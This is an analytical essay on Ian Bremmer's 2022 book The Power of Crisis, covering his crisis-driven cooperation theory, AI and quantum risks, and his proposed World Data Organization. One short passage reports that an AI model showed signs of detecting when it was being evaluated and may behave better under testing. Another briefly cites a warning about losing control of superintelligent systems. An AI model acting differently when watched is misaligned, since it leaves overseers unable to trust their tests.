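# Ian Bremmer's "The Power of Crisis" (2022) on AI and disruptive technology

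## How a crisis is supposed to produce cooperation

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist and the founder of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. In *The Power of Crisis*, which Simon & Schuster published on 17 May 2022, he argues that pandemics, climate change and disruptive technologies could frighten rival governments into building institutions they lack. He uses "disruptive technologies" to mean AI and other algorithms, workplace automation, autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, biotechnology and quantum computing. The first of the book's four chapters covers political conflict inside the United States and between the United States and China, and each of the others covers one of the three threats. The text went to print on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine and nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bremmer had time to add only a short addendum on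 the war. He wrote in *From crisis to opportunity*, a newsletter essay that appeared with the book, that he would have given the war a chapter if he had had six more weeks.

### The world Bremmer starts from

Bremmer's argument starts from a condition he calls the G-Zero, in which no country or group of countries can or will lead on global problems. The name is a play on the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. The idea predates the book. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks for 2011* (2011) ranked it first among that year's dangers.

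Bremmer explains this in *We are in a geopolitical recession* (2022), a World Economic Forum interview at Davos. Founders design an institution to fit the balance of power of their day, but power then shifts, the institution stays the same, and governments stop treating it as legitimate. Russia has a permanent veto on the UN Security Council because the Soviet Union was among the victors of 1945, while Germany and Japan, which Bremmer considers far more committed to the UN Charter, have no permanent seat because they lost. He also cites NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, which by his figures covered less than half of the trade between its members by the time Donald Trump became president, because so much of that trade had moved into services and data. NAFTA is an odd example for his purposes, because the three governments renegotiated and replaced it after Trump threatened to withdraw,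 not out of shared fear.

Bremmer expects more crises because weak institutions prevent fewer of them. He also thinks only crises are likely to get those institutions rebuilt, because two obstacles block the usual process of reform.

The first obstacle is American division. The opening chapter, *Two Collisions*, cites a 2019 poll in which 73 percent of Americans said that Republican and Democratic voters disagreed on basic facts as well as on policy, and early 2021 polling in which 41 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans described the other side as enemies. Bremmer traces this division to widening wealth gaps, the cost of election campaigns, partisan media and the long effects of institutional racism. The second obstacle is the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, whose governments treat their differences as irreconcilable even though their economies depend on each other.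 Bremmer told the podcaster Robert Bryce in May 2022 that neither problem would go away in the next five to ten years, and that cooperation would have to come in spite of both. He therefore needs the rivals only to work together on a few problems, even if they don't reconcile, agree about democracy or stop fighting about everything else.

### From fear to institutions

Bremmer's mechanism has four steps. A threat appears that no government can handle alone. Leaders, and the voters and companies they answer to, fear it more than they fear one another. That fear creates enough trust for limited cooperation on that problem. Governments then turn the cooperation into an institution that outlasts the fear. Bremmer sums up the first half of this in Chapter 1, writing that "nothing inspires cooperation like fear of a common threat". On PBS NewsHour, two days after publication, he called the result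 a "step function", meaning a sudden jump to stronger institutions after three decades of slow erosion.

Sean Speer, who interviewed Bremmer for the Canadian outlet The Hub in May 2023, described the threats as collective action problems. Every government gains if somebody solves the problem, and each gains more if the others do the work. Fear makes failure look worse, but a frightened government can still put itself first, for instance by hoarding vaccines. The theory therefore has to explain what would lead frightened governments to share the burden, and at least one reviewer noticed that this is its least developed part.

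Bremmer fills the gap mostly with history. His favourite example is the first meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. He said in Marketplace's *Can global economic crises result in better international cooperation* (2022) that Reagan asked whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, Gorbachev said yes, and Reagan promised the same in return. Bremmer calls this a breakthrough for arms control. That is a lot to claim for one exchange, and the anecdote illustrates his theory more than it tests it. The official record, the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), shows Reagan opening their first private session more conventionally, by telling Gorbachev that the two of them could really talk now. The treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles came two years later, after a summit in Reykjavik that ended without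 a deal. Both men had also feared nuclear weapons for decades, so they already had a reason to cooperate.

The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence. In October 1962 the two superpowers came close to nuclear war, and the following June they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The arrangement lasted even though the two sides had little trust in each other. But it was very limited, and the arms race continued.

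World War II and the Marshall Plan are much bigger cases and fit less well. In *Transforming the World through Crises* (2022), an essay for the journal *Horizons* based on the book, Bremmer credits the war with creating the institutions and alliances that helped keep the peace for decades. But the war wrecked much of the world first, and he hopes to avoid a crisis on that scale. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid to rebuild western Europe, produced a durable coalition against communism. Fear motivated this cooperation too, but it was fear of a rival, and it united allies against that rival. Of these four cases, only Cuba and Geneva show adversaries cooperating with each other, which is what Bremmer needs from the United States and China.

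### What makes a crisis the right size

Bremmer calls a useful crisis a "Goldilocks crisis". In Papini's *The geopolitics of crisis*, an interview for a Bocconi University magazine, he defined it as one dangerous enough to force governments to work together on their most important problems but not so destructive that it paralyses them. At Davos he compared it to the psychological state of "flow": people coast when nothing challenges them, give up when they are overwhelmed, and do their best work in between. Nuclear war of the kind shown in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that gave him nightmares at school, would be too destructive to qualify.

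Bremmer's examples of crises too small to matter include crack cocaine in the 1980s, which devastated Black neighbourhoods in American cities, and the early effects of climate change on the Maldives and Bangladesh. These were disasters for the people who lived through them, so size here cannot simply mean the number of dead. They were small in his sense because they didn't frighten anyone with the power to respond.

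The minimum size of a useful crisis also varies. Bremmer said in a June 2022 interview with the journalist Mosheh Oinounou, published as *In conversation*, that a more divided country needs a bigger crisis to pull it together. On PBS he added that strong institutions can also raise the minimum, because a government that feels secure can shrug off a shock. If division raises that minimum but not the maximum, the range of useful crises shrinks as a country becomes more divided. This conclusion, which Bremmer doesn't draw, is awkward for a theory meant for badly divided times.

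Bremmer states those two limits explicitly. Two further conditions are inferences from how he handles his examples. The first is that governments must be exposed at the same time. In his account of 2008, the G20 governments acted together because the financial crash threatened all of them at once. He told Papini that the cooperation then faded because the crash did not do enough lasting damage to force governments to solve the underlying problems. The second is agreement on the facts. Bremmer said at Davos that nobody can respond effectively to a crisis until everyone agrees on what the crisis is, and his account of climate change relies heavily on such agreement, though he leaves it out of his definition.

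### Covid-19, Ukraine and climate change

Bremmer originally planned to write about US-China relations, climate and technology, but Covid-19 arrived a few months after he began, according to GZERO Media's *The crisis we need*, a summary by a colleague at his own media company. The pandemic killed at least 15 million people, by the figure he uses. He called it "too divided and too small" in a video he released the day before the book's publication.

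His reasons closely match the conditions. For a few weeks Americans were frightened together, and Congress passed enormous relief packages. Then vaccines arrived in record time, many people decided that the disease mainly threatened the old and the sick, and the parties turned it into an election issue. China had suppressed the virus early, concluded that its methods worked, and later refused Western vaccines when new variants beat them. The two powers felt the danger at different times and blamed each other throughout. This is a problem for the theory, because good early cooperation on vaccines reduced the fear, and with it the pressure to build anything permanent.

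European countries, by contrast, did cooperate. Richer EU members paid for a large recovery package for poorer ones, and the EU took charge of buying vaccines for all members. Bremmer attributes this to lessons from the eurozone debt crisis a decade earlier. But the crisis was the same size on both sides of the Atlantic, so its size can't explain why Europe cooperated when the United States and China did not. Europe already had a common institution to distribute the money, and the United States and China had nothing like it. This suggests fear may work best at strengthening institutions that already exist, which is a weaker claim than Bremmer's argument about AI requires.

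Bremmer counts the invasion of Ukraine as a success for the theory. The *Horizons* essay lists the toughest sanctions ever placed on a G20 economy, a promise to more than double German defence spending, Finland and Sweden on their way into NATO, and a 424–8 vote in the House of Representatives to suspend normal trade relations with Russia and Belarus. Western governments hardly disputed the facts, and each month of war confirmed them. Yet he conceded to Oinounou that only the West had united. As with the Marshall Plan, these governments were frightened of another government. The *Horizons* essay calls the war a Goldilocks crisis but says that repairing global cooperation more widely will take something bigger. GZERO Media's summary goes further and says that neither the war nor the pandemic was big enough.

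Bremmer's answer to the problem of allies and rivals, as he told Papini, is that cooperation always begins among like-minded countries. He hopes their success on a few important issues will persuade others to join in a limited way, but nothing in the Ukraine case shows this happening.

Bremmer finds climate change the most encouraging case. It threatens every region, it keeps getting visibly worse, and some 195 governments have accepted that the planet has warmed by about 1.2°C and that humans caused it. Large sums have gone into renewable energy even though Washington and Beijing have not led the effort. Much of the pressure has come from European governments, American mayors and governors, banks and young activists. In his summary of *The Power of Crisis* for the Next Big Idea Club, Bremmer said there is "no more fake news on climate". That was too optimistic. In September 2025 Trump, president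 again, told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a con job.

The climate record supports part of the mechanism. Fear of warming has moved a lot of money, but much of the response has come from people acting in parallel, without having to agree on a joint plan. Bremmer told The Hub in 2023 that the world would miss the 1.5°C target, that 2.6°C looked most likely, and that as a political scientist he could argue for 3°C because there was so little global coordination. The order of events also fits the mechanism poorly. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the science, in 1988, when, by Bremmer's account, climate was still a cause for activists. The IPCC came first and helped produce the agreement on facts that he regards as the source of progress.

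### Whether technology fits

Bremmer is unsure whether disruptive technology, the threat he ranks highest, is a Goldilocks crisis. In the Next Big Idea summary, he calls it one "(hopefully)", then adds, "I'm not sure if it is." He explains that, unlike the other threats, it was not yet directly in front of people in 2022, though it was coming fast. In the video, he said he was not confident it qualified, and that if it didn't, humanity would not be around for long. He told Papini that technology was the most frightening of the three threats because too few people recognised it and there was no consensus that it was a problem to solve.

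By that standard, technology fell short in 2022 because it scared too few people with power. Bremmer worries that it could later become too large a crisis to manage. Climate change took decades to grow from an activists' cause into a crisis that governments took seriously, and they still had time to respond once they did. GZERO Media's summary warns that new technologies might create challenges faster than anyone can handle. If so, a danger could grow very quickly from too small to notice to too large to manage. According to the newsletter essay, the outcome depends largely on how governments deal with the technology companies, which Bremmer regards as the more important actors. In May 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, he told The Hub that AI posed a real existential risk. Asked about the book's reputation for optimism, he said he preferred the word "hopeful" and was not sure that any of this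 was going to work.

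## Why Bremmer ranks technology as the greatest threat

Bremmer's main complaint about technology is that companies release it before anyone has checked what it does to people. In the *Horizons* essay, he points out that even in a pandemic, doctors don't give a new drug to large numbers of people until somebody has tested whether it works, how long the protection lasts and what the side effects are. But companies release algorithms that shape what people see, buy and believe, and he writes that "no testing is done at all". He thinks nobody would tolerate this from a company selling vaccines or genetically modified food.

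Bremmer's claim of "no testing" is too strong, and a page later he writes that companies test algorithms on whole populations in real time. Social media companies constantly show two versions of a feed to different groups of users and often keep the one that holds attention longer. But in 2022 there was mostly no check for harm before release by someone with the power to block it, so the comparison is fair on that narrower point.

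The comparison with drug trials works less well as a guide to what testing would involve. A drug trial follows individual patients and counts deaths or infections. In an interview recorded for CAFE on 9 May 2022, the former prosecutor Preet Bharara asked Bremmer what the equivalent measures were for algorithms. Bremmer suggested belief in conspiracy theories, political polarisation, depression and addictive behaviour, and admitted that these are indirect. Polarisation is also a property of a whole society, so a trial on ten thousand users could miss an effect that appears only once their relatives, newspapers and politicians all use the same feed. Unlike an approved drug, which stays the same, an algorithm can also be changed by its company every day.

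Governments have since filled part of the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act, which negotiators agreed a few weeks before the book came out, makes the largest platforms assess risks such as those to elections and mental health. They must do so every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. But the companies do much of this testing themselves, and unlike drug makers they don't need a regulator's approval to launch. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring come closer to drug regulation, because suppliers must show that a system meets set requirements before they sell it. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on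 AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Unlike a drug, an AI model might also behave better during testing than in use. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, describes more signs that the model could detect when testers were evaluating it.

Bremmer ranks technology above climate change, which he estimates threatens hundreds of millions of lives, partly because new technologies are poorly tested and partly because they change so quickly. In a passage of the book quoted in Axios' *New Ian Bremmer book unpacks globe's "biggest risk of all"* (2022), he calls the speed of technological change "the biggest risk of all". He adds in the newsletter essay that governments aren't equipped even to identify the dangers. On the podcast *Future Hindsight* in September 2022, he compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons.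 He said governments had spent decades limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, with fair success, but had not begun to discuss limits on several newer technologies that could do as much damage within five to ten years. His ranking therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how poorly governments are prepared for it, so it could change if they caught up.

### Automation, weapons and cyberattacks

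Bremmer's evidence on automation is a 2019 finding from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that workers with graduate or professional degrees would be almost four times as exposed to AI as workers with only a high school diploma. He calls this exposure to "AI displacement", a stronger claim than Brookings made. Its researchers measured exposure by comparing the wording of AI patents with job descriptions. A high score meant that AI could do something relevant to the job, which might help the worker as easily as replace them.

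A year later, in The Hub's *Pandemics, AI, and climate change*, Bremmer explained how automation could become a political crisis. Trade and robots displaced workers over decades, which gave governments time to respond. AI could displace workers within one generation, and he expected revolution if governments didn't retrain them and find them productive work. But he called this the smallest of three AI dangers. He worried more about bots that people can't tell from humans, which could destroy the shared sense of truth that democracy needs, and about millions of people having powerful AI tools.

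The employment evidence so far shows a limited effect, mostly on the young. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026), and AI can't easily explain that drop. These effects are not close to a revolution, though four years is a short time to judge a forecast about a generation.

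Bremmer worries about autonomous weapons partly because software will calculate when and how to strike without human oversight. He told Bharara that he was especially worried about small rogue states and armed groups acquiring these weapons. His example was a drone that flew within about six metres of Angela Merkel when she was German chancellor and took her photograph. He said she would be dead if it had been armed. But an activist was flying that drone by remote control, at a campaign rally in 2013, so the incident shows that cheap drones can get past bodyguards but is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

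His more useful example is Islamic State, which by his account gained access to almost a billion dollars in hard currency when it captured Mosul in 2014, yet never attempted a serious cyberattack. The best it managed was to fake some websites, including one for Mercedes-Benz, and collect the advertising revenue. Bremmer thinks the group lacked programmers, and he expected such groups to overcome this within five or ten years. If skill was the obstacle, AI that writes code could remove it much faster than money could. The same reasoning applies to biology. He told The Hub that about a hundred people had both the expertise and the technology to create a new smallpox virus, and that the number was exploding.

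Bremmer argues that cyberweapons are more likely to be used than nuclear weapons because they are cheaper, simpler and harder to police or deter. They are clearly used more, since governments and criminals use them every day. He is less consistent about how much harm they can do. In the newsletter essay he calls them less destructive than nuclear weapons, but in the *Horizons* essay he says they have nearly as much potential to terrorise cities and bring down economies, and may soon have more.

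The war in Ukraine was an early test. Bharara asked why Russia hadn't launched the huge cyberattacks many people had predicted. Bremmer replied that the attacks had been small, or that technology companies had helped Ukraine stop them, and that Russia had not yet attacked at scale or outside Ukraine. The next day the United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia for an attack on the satellite company Viasat. The attack had cut connections in Ukraine on the morning of the invasion and disrupted remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. It was serious, but far less destructive than a nuclear strike. Bremmer also told Bharara that Russia had restrained its criminal hackers in 2021, after President Biden warned Vladimir Putin that the United States would hit back. If he is right about that, governments can deter at least some cyberattacks.

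### The quantum first strike

The argument that has drawn the most praise concerns quantum computers. These machines use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Bremmer gave Bharara the fullest version of the argument:

1. Quantum research has moved from published papers into private laboratories, so American and Chinese companies increasingly can't tell how far ahead or behind they are.
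2. A serious breakthrough would let one country break all encryption, including whatever protects its rival's most important secrets.
3. A lead of even six months could be decisive, because the country in second place might never catch up.
4. A government that learned its rival was about to succeed would do almost anything to prevent it, possibly including a military strike.

Bremmer contrasts this with the nuclear arms race, in which even a five-year lead in missile accuracy didn't fundamentally change the balance. He concludes that Washington and Beijing both have a strong reason to agree on limits before either gets there.

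In a review excerpted on Book Marks, *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman called this "perhaps the most original section" of the book and found the analysis compelling. He was less sure of Bremmer's hopeful ending, and wrote that it would be nice to believe him. Kevin Allison, of Bremmer's own company, Eurasia Group, had made a similar argument about quantum computing shortly after Google announced a milestone in the field in October 2019. In *Why quantum computing could be a geopolitical time bomb*, he warned that a country might lash out on discovering that a rival had cracked its codes, and that fear for the safety of deposits could cause a run on the banks. Allison thought the main danger was surprise, which more openness about research and stronger encryption would reduce. In Bremmer's version, the attack comes before the breakthrough, which makes the argument more alarming but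 harder to sustain.

It requires that nobody can change their defences in time, that the advantage is decisive, and that the rival can see the advantage coming.

The claim about defences is the weakest. A large quantum computer would break the public-key systems, such as RSA, that strangers use to agree on a secret key over the internet. RSA is secure because ordinary computers take far too long to find the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find them quickly. But much encryption uses a key that both sides already share. The best general quantum attack on this kind of encryption only reduces the search from N possible keys to roughly the square root of N steps. For a 256-bit key, this cuts the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach.

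Public-key systems can be replaced too. The US standards agency NIST began asking for quantum-resistant designs in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. Five days before Bremmer spoke to Bharara, Biden signed a memorandum that set 2035 as the target for moving vulnerable government systems to quantum-resistant cryptography. China started its own search for new algorithms in 2025. That October, the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant key agreement.

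New encryption doesn't protect messages that a rival has already copied and stored. The mathematician Michele Mosca expresses the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change the system, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old one. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. An agency that needs 25 years of secrecy and ten years to change its systems is already too late unless the quantum computer is more than 35 years away. This is a good reason to change systems quickly, but it does little to justify starting a war, because a strike could only delay the decryption of copied files.

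It's also unclear whether the advantage would be decisive. Reading an enemy's messages is very valuable, as Britain found when it broke German ciphers in World War II. But it wouldn't destroy the other side's nuclear submarines, and a government that attacked a nuclear power to protect its secrets would risk nuclear retaliation. Bremmer also doesn't explain why the second country could never catch up, since a codebreaking machine in California wouldn't stop China from building one in Hefei.

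Bremmer's argument requires a rival to see the breakthrough coming, but he starts from the premise that the work is secret. A government that doesn't know how far the other side has got can't know when to strike. A country that had broken its rival's codes would also have every reason to hide it, as Britain hid its wartime codebreaking until the 1970s. The argument works only if it is changed so that secrecy makes a false alarm believable, and a government attacks a laboratory that was nowhere near success. That risk seems more realistic than the one Bremmer describes.

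By May 2023 Bremmer was less worried about quantum computing. He told The Hub that it was further away than advanced AI, involved far fewer actors, and was "being discussed and prepared for".

AI has since raised a similar problem sooner. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency had asked them to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with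 the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

Bremmer had pictured two governments watching each other, but in this case two competing companies held the discoveries and told their own government about them. Other governments learned from public statements that the weaknesses existed. So far the response has been requests and restrictions rather than strikes, though weaknesses that pose no immediate public threat are a much milder case than the sudden loss of every secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, which would make any lead short.

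However, AI makes defence harder. Quantum-resistant encryption is designed to withstand known quantum attacks, but someone may still find a new mathematical attack. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process.

### Companies as sovereigns

Bremmer considers the large technology companies sovereign over the digital world, meaning that they have final authority there. In remarks to reporters quoted in the Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*, he contrasted them with older multinationals. An oil company operates in physical places that governments already rule, well or badly, whereas technology companies built the digital space themselves, set its rules and control its algorithms. As an example, he cited Facebook and Twitter's response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when they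 suspended a sitting president's accounts without asking any court or legislature.

Technology companies are part of the problem because they decide what to release, but any remedy also has to involve them. The *Horizons* essay argues that identifying cyberattacks and disinformation is now mainly their job, and that governments can't write workable rules without them. Microsoft and other companies helped defend Ukraine's networks, for example. The weakness of this arrangement is that the companies whose products cause the harm also hold much of the information needed to measure it.

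Calling technology companies "sovereign" overstates their position. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, a summary of Bremmer's 2021 essay, answers "Not really". The companies' staff, data centres and bank accounts are all in territory that some government controls. Bremmer himself praises the EU for using the size of its market to set data and privacy rules for the whole world, which would be difficult if the companies had final authority. He also writes, in a passage quoted by Axios, that arguably no non-state actor in history has come close to their geopolitical influence, but the English East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India.

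Governments have also pushed back since 2022. *Digital Disintegration* describes how states have used export controls on advanced chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms to regain authority over AI. Bremmer has changed his account too, and in a later essay, introduced in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he describes state power and technology power as fusing. That fits the cryptography case better than his original claim does. The government asked for a pause and the statement didn't include one, but the companies had already shared their findings with the government.

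### What Bremmer meant by AI

In 2022 Bremmer used "AI" mainly to mean systems that recommend, monitor and automate. In lines quoted by Axios, the book describes companies using it to find the most efficient ways of changing human behaviour for profit. He told Bharara that personality used to come from nature and nurture, and now comes from "nature, nurture, and algorithm". He had China in mind when discussing surveillance, because a few apps there hold most people's data and the state can use it to reward or discourage behaviour. He thinks this helps authoritarian governments in a way that technology did not 20 or 30 years ago.

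Bharara read out a passage in which Bremmer says AI's greatest risk is that one country might gain an "insurmountable lead" and with it control over the world order. Bremmer compared such a country to Facebook, which can spot every promising start-up on its platform and then buy it, promote it or kill it. A government with that lead could do the same to other countries.

In the same interview, Bremmer also mentioned artificial general intelligence that learns from itself and, within days or even moments, becomes far more capable than anything its rivals have or could understand. His claim about a decisive lead makes the most sense for this kind of system, because the lead would compound, while a codebreaking machine doesn't improve itself. But the danger he saw was that the country falling behind might attack. He didn't discuss whether the leading country could control the system it had built.

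Bremmer also didn't include loss of control among the three AI dangers he listed for The Hub in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. When he called AI an existential risk there, he meant that malicious or careless people would misuse it. His guest Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later warned about loss of control on Bremmer's own programme, in GZERO Media's *AI superintelligence is coming. Should we be worried?* He said that humanity mostly fixes problems after they happen, as Bremmer's theory expects, but that it must prevent the loss of control of superintelligent systems before it happens.

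## The World Data Organization and Bremmer's other proposals

Bremmer's main institutional answer to these dangers is a World Data Organization (WDO), an international body that would set common rules for data and AI. He proposed it in Tokyo on 18 November 2019, two and a half years before the book was published, according to Eurasia Group's *Ian Bremmer delivers speech "The End of the American Order"* (2019). His main worry then was that China was building a separate technology system, with its own standards, infrastructure and supply chains.

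### Two bodies and an invitation to China

In *The End of the American Order*, the text of that speech, Bremmer (2019) called for two organisations. One would be a counterpart to the IPCC. The other, the WDO, would be a digital version of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules and has a procedure for settling disputes between member states. A permanent secretariat would work out norms on AI, data, privacy, citizens' rights and intellectual property, and a "judiciary mechanism" would enforce them.

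The two jobs overlapped in the speech, because Bremmer wanted the IPCC-like body to establish ground rules as well. The IPCC has never done that for climate, and leaves such decisions to governments. *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now* separated the jobs more clearly: unbiased observers would work out where the digital world was heading, and the WDO would handle the rules. But the essay's "enforcement mechanism" exists to help mediate disagreements, and mediation, unlike a court ruling, requires both sides to agree.

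The United States, Europe and Japan would join first. The Americans would bring companies and inventions, the Europeans experience with regulation, and Japan a society willing to try new technology. Bremmer expected India to hesitate, and he admitted that Americans and Europeans disagree about privacy and surveillance. China would eventually join, because membership would be its best way to reach Western consumers. If China, Russia and Iran stayed out, most of the world economy would at least be on the same side of what he called a new "Berlin Wall of data".

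Under this plan, the democracies would unite because they feared China's version of technology, as western Europe once united against communism, and China would join for the money, so the plan doesn't depend on a shared fear of technology itself. Bremmer's own account also weakens the offer, because he writes that the trade war showed Beijing how much it relied on American technology and that it was spending enormous sums to become self-sufficient. China has less need to join as it gets closer to that goal. But Bremmer (2022), in *State of the World Summit Speech 2022*, pointed out that the EU, the United States and Japan still bought nearly 40 percent of China's exports, a share that had barely moved in a decade. That gives them a lot of leverage, but to use it over data rules, Western governments would have to threaten their own importers.

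The WTO is the obvious precedent for a WDO. China joined in 2001, and GZERO Media's *The case for a global tech policeman* notes that membership led Beijing to accept market forces only up to a point and didn't make its politics more liberal. *Tumult in the Trading System* (2023) agrees that China's rise brought on a crisis in the trading system but argues that blaming Chinese state capitalism is misleading. Its subtitle also points to declining American power in the institution. If so, a WDO could run into the same trouble even if China kept its promises.

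The name quickly attracted people who wanted different things from such an organisation, and they might struggle to agree on its rules. Two days after the Tokyo speech, Andrew Yang, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, proposed a World Data Organization in a televised debate. Yang also thought people should own their data and be paid for it. *Do We Need a World Data Organization?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomed the idea as a way to keep data moving across borders. In GZERO Media's *As technology and A.I. evolve, do we need a WTO for data?*, Bremmer said he wasn't sure what Yang meant, but suggested that governments could use the organisation to pool data and share it with researchers and companies, so that Google and Facebook didn't pull further ahead. He doubted that data ownership would work, since it isn't clear whether a text message belongs to the sender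 or the recipient.

### An illustration: medical records

Bremmer doesn't set out a procedure for disputes, so this invented example uses the WTO's. Countries A and B belong to the WDO. A company in B runs a health app that is popular in A. It wants to copy patients' records from A to servers in B to train an AI model that diagnoses disease. A's government forbids this. B's government complains that A is using privacy as an excuse to protect its own AI companies.

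The assessment panel could help with the facts. It might report how often such models reproduce records from their training data, and whether the company could train the model on servers in A instead. It might also examine whether removing names protects patients, which it often doesn't, because an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis can be enough to identify someone. If the two governments disagreed only about the size of the risk, a good report might resolve the disagreement, but the panel couldn't tell A how much risk to accept.

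The secretariat would then point to whatever norm the members had agreed on, perhaps that records may leave a country if the destination protects them equally well. If talks failed, judges would rule. If they found B's privacy law too weak, they would tell B to strengthen it and A to allow the transfer once B had done so.

The company isn't a member of the WDO, so the ruling binds only governments A and B, and carrying it out is up to them. If the company breaks B's new law, B can fine it and A can block the app. If B refuses to pass the law, A can keep its ban, and the judges might let A retaliate, for instance by shutting B's other companies out of its market. B could do the same if A refused to lift the ban. A government willing to accept the consequences can keep refusing or leave the WDO altogether, and the WDO couldn't make it obey.

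AI adds a problem that most trade disputes don't have. If the company copied the records before the ruling, deleting them wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them. The judges would have to order B to make the company delete the model. There is a national precedent from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete algorithms it had built with users' pictures. But if the judges took two years to decide, the company might well have replaced the model already.

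### Whether a WDO could make companies change

In its review of *The Power of Crisis*, The New Republic objects that the IPCC can't make Shell or Exxon go green, and that a WDO couldn't make the biggest technology companies change their behavior either. The objection holds for the assessment panel, which could only inform people.

This objection is less convincing against a body like the WTO, which has no police either. Its members write the rules into their own laws, and their customs officers apply them. If a government loses a case and ignores the ruling, the WTO can authorise the winner to impose tariffs on it, and most governments comply in the end. A WDO could likewise reach companies through national regulators, some of which already have real power. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and fined TikTok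 €530 million in 2025, mostly over transfers to China.

The Irish regulator that fined Meta was enforcing EU law and didn't need a world body to do so. A World Data Organization would help only where regulators are weaker or where two countries' rules conflict. In Meta's case, the conflict ended when the EU and the US put a new data agreement into effect less than two months after the fine.

The WTO also became a worse model shortly after Bremmer chose it. In December 2019, about three weeks after the Tokyo speech, its appeals court stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Several governments that lost cases have since stalled the rulings by appealing to the court, which has no judges to hear them. Bremmer's proposal needs the United States to help set up a new judiciary, despite its role in disabling this one.

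It isn't clear that the book includes the judges. The New Republic describes the book's WDO as a source of unbiased information, like the IPCC, on how companies gather and use personal data. In Yang's summary of the book, it would create "rules of the road" for AI and consumer data. On publication day, Bremmer told Marketplace that AI needed a world data organization because the WTO wouldn't do the job. None of these accounts mentions a court or a penalty. Bremmer seems to have merged the two bodies from 2019 and played down enforcement, though the summaries are too short to be sure. If so, The New Republic's objection applies more strongly to the book than to the original plan. The same review reports that he wants an international force to prevent deforestation, so he wasn't against enforcement in general.

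### The World Data Organization in Beijing

A Chinese organisation with this name now exists. According to SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as "WTO for Data"* (2026), written for a European project that follows standard-setting in China, it opened on 30 March 2026 with more than 200 members from over 40 countries. Nearly 70 percent of the members were companies. Its secretary-general is a former chairman of the state-owned phone company China Mobile. Its charter covers research, training, certification, help with compliance and a collection of the world's data rules. The Belt and Road Portal (2026), a Chinese government website, describes it as a voluntary, non-governmental body of organisations and individuals, so it has no authority over states.

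Bremmer wanted democratic governments to write the rules and then invite China, but the Chinese set up the organisation in Beijing and invited everyone else. SESEC's analysts expect China to use it to promote data sovereignty, the principle that each state controls the data on its territory.

So far its work looks like that of an industry association. 胡 and 赵 (2026), in *世界数据组织航运贸易数字化专业委员会成立*, for the state news agency Xinhua, describe a new committee on digital shipping. They put the organisation's membership at just over a hundred and don't explain the difference from the launch figure. A week later 高 (2026), in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*, also for Xinhua, counted five branches, in health care, shipping, energy, open-source data and cooperation with South-East Asia. The organisation had also signed a cooperation memorandum with the DONA Foundation, which looks after a system of permanent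 identifiers for digital files. None of this would settle a dispute like the one over medical records. But if enough companies adopt a standard for electronic shipping documents, that standard can become normal practice without a treaty.

### Proposals that don't need China

Several of Bremmer's smaller ideas require no agreement between rival governments. In the book's first chapter, he proposes making social media companies responsible for disinformation on their platforms. In the United States, this would require Congress to change Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The First Amendment would still protect a lot of false speech, and companies that feared penalties would probably delete many true but disputed posts.

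Bremmer also suggests that the companies and individuals who support PBS and NPR, the American public broadcasters, could fund a nonpartisan social network. Like those broadcasters, it would be public but not run by the state. The New Republic found it "utterly unconvincing" that these donors could compete with Facebook. They now have less money to spare because Congress withdrew federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025, leaving them to make up the shortfall.

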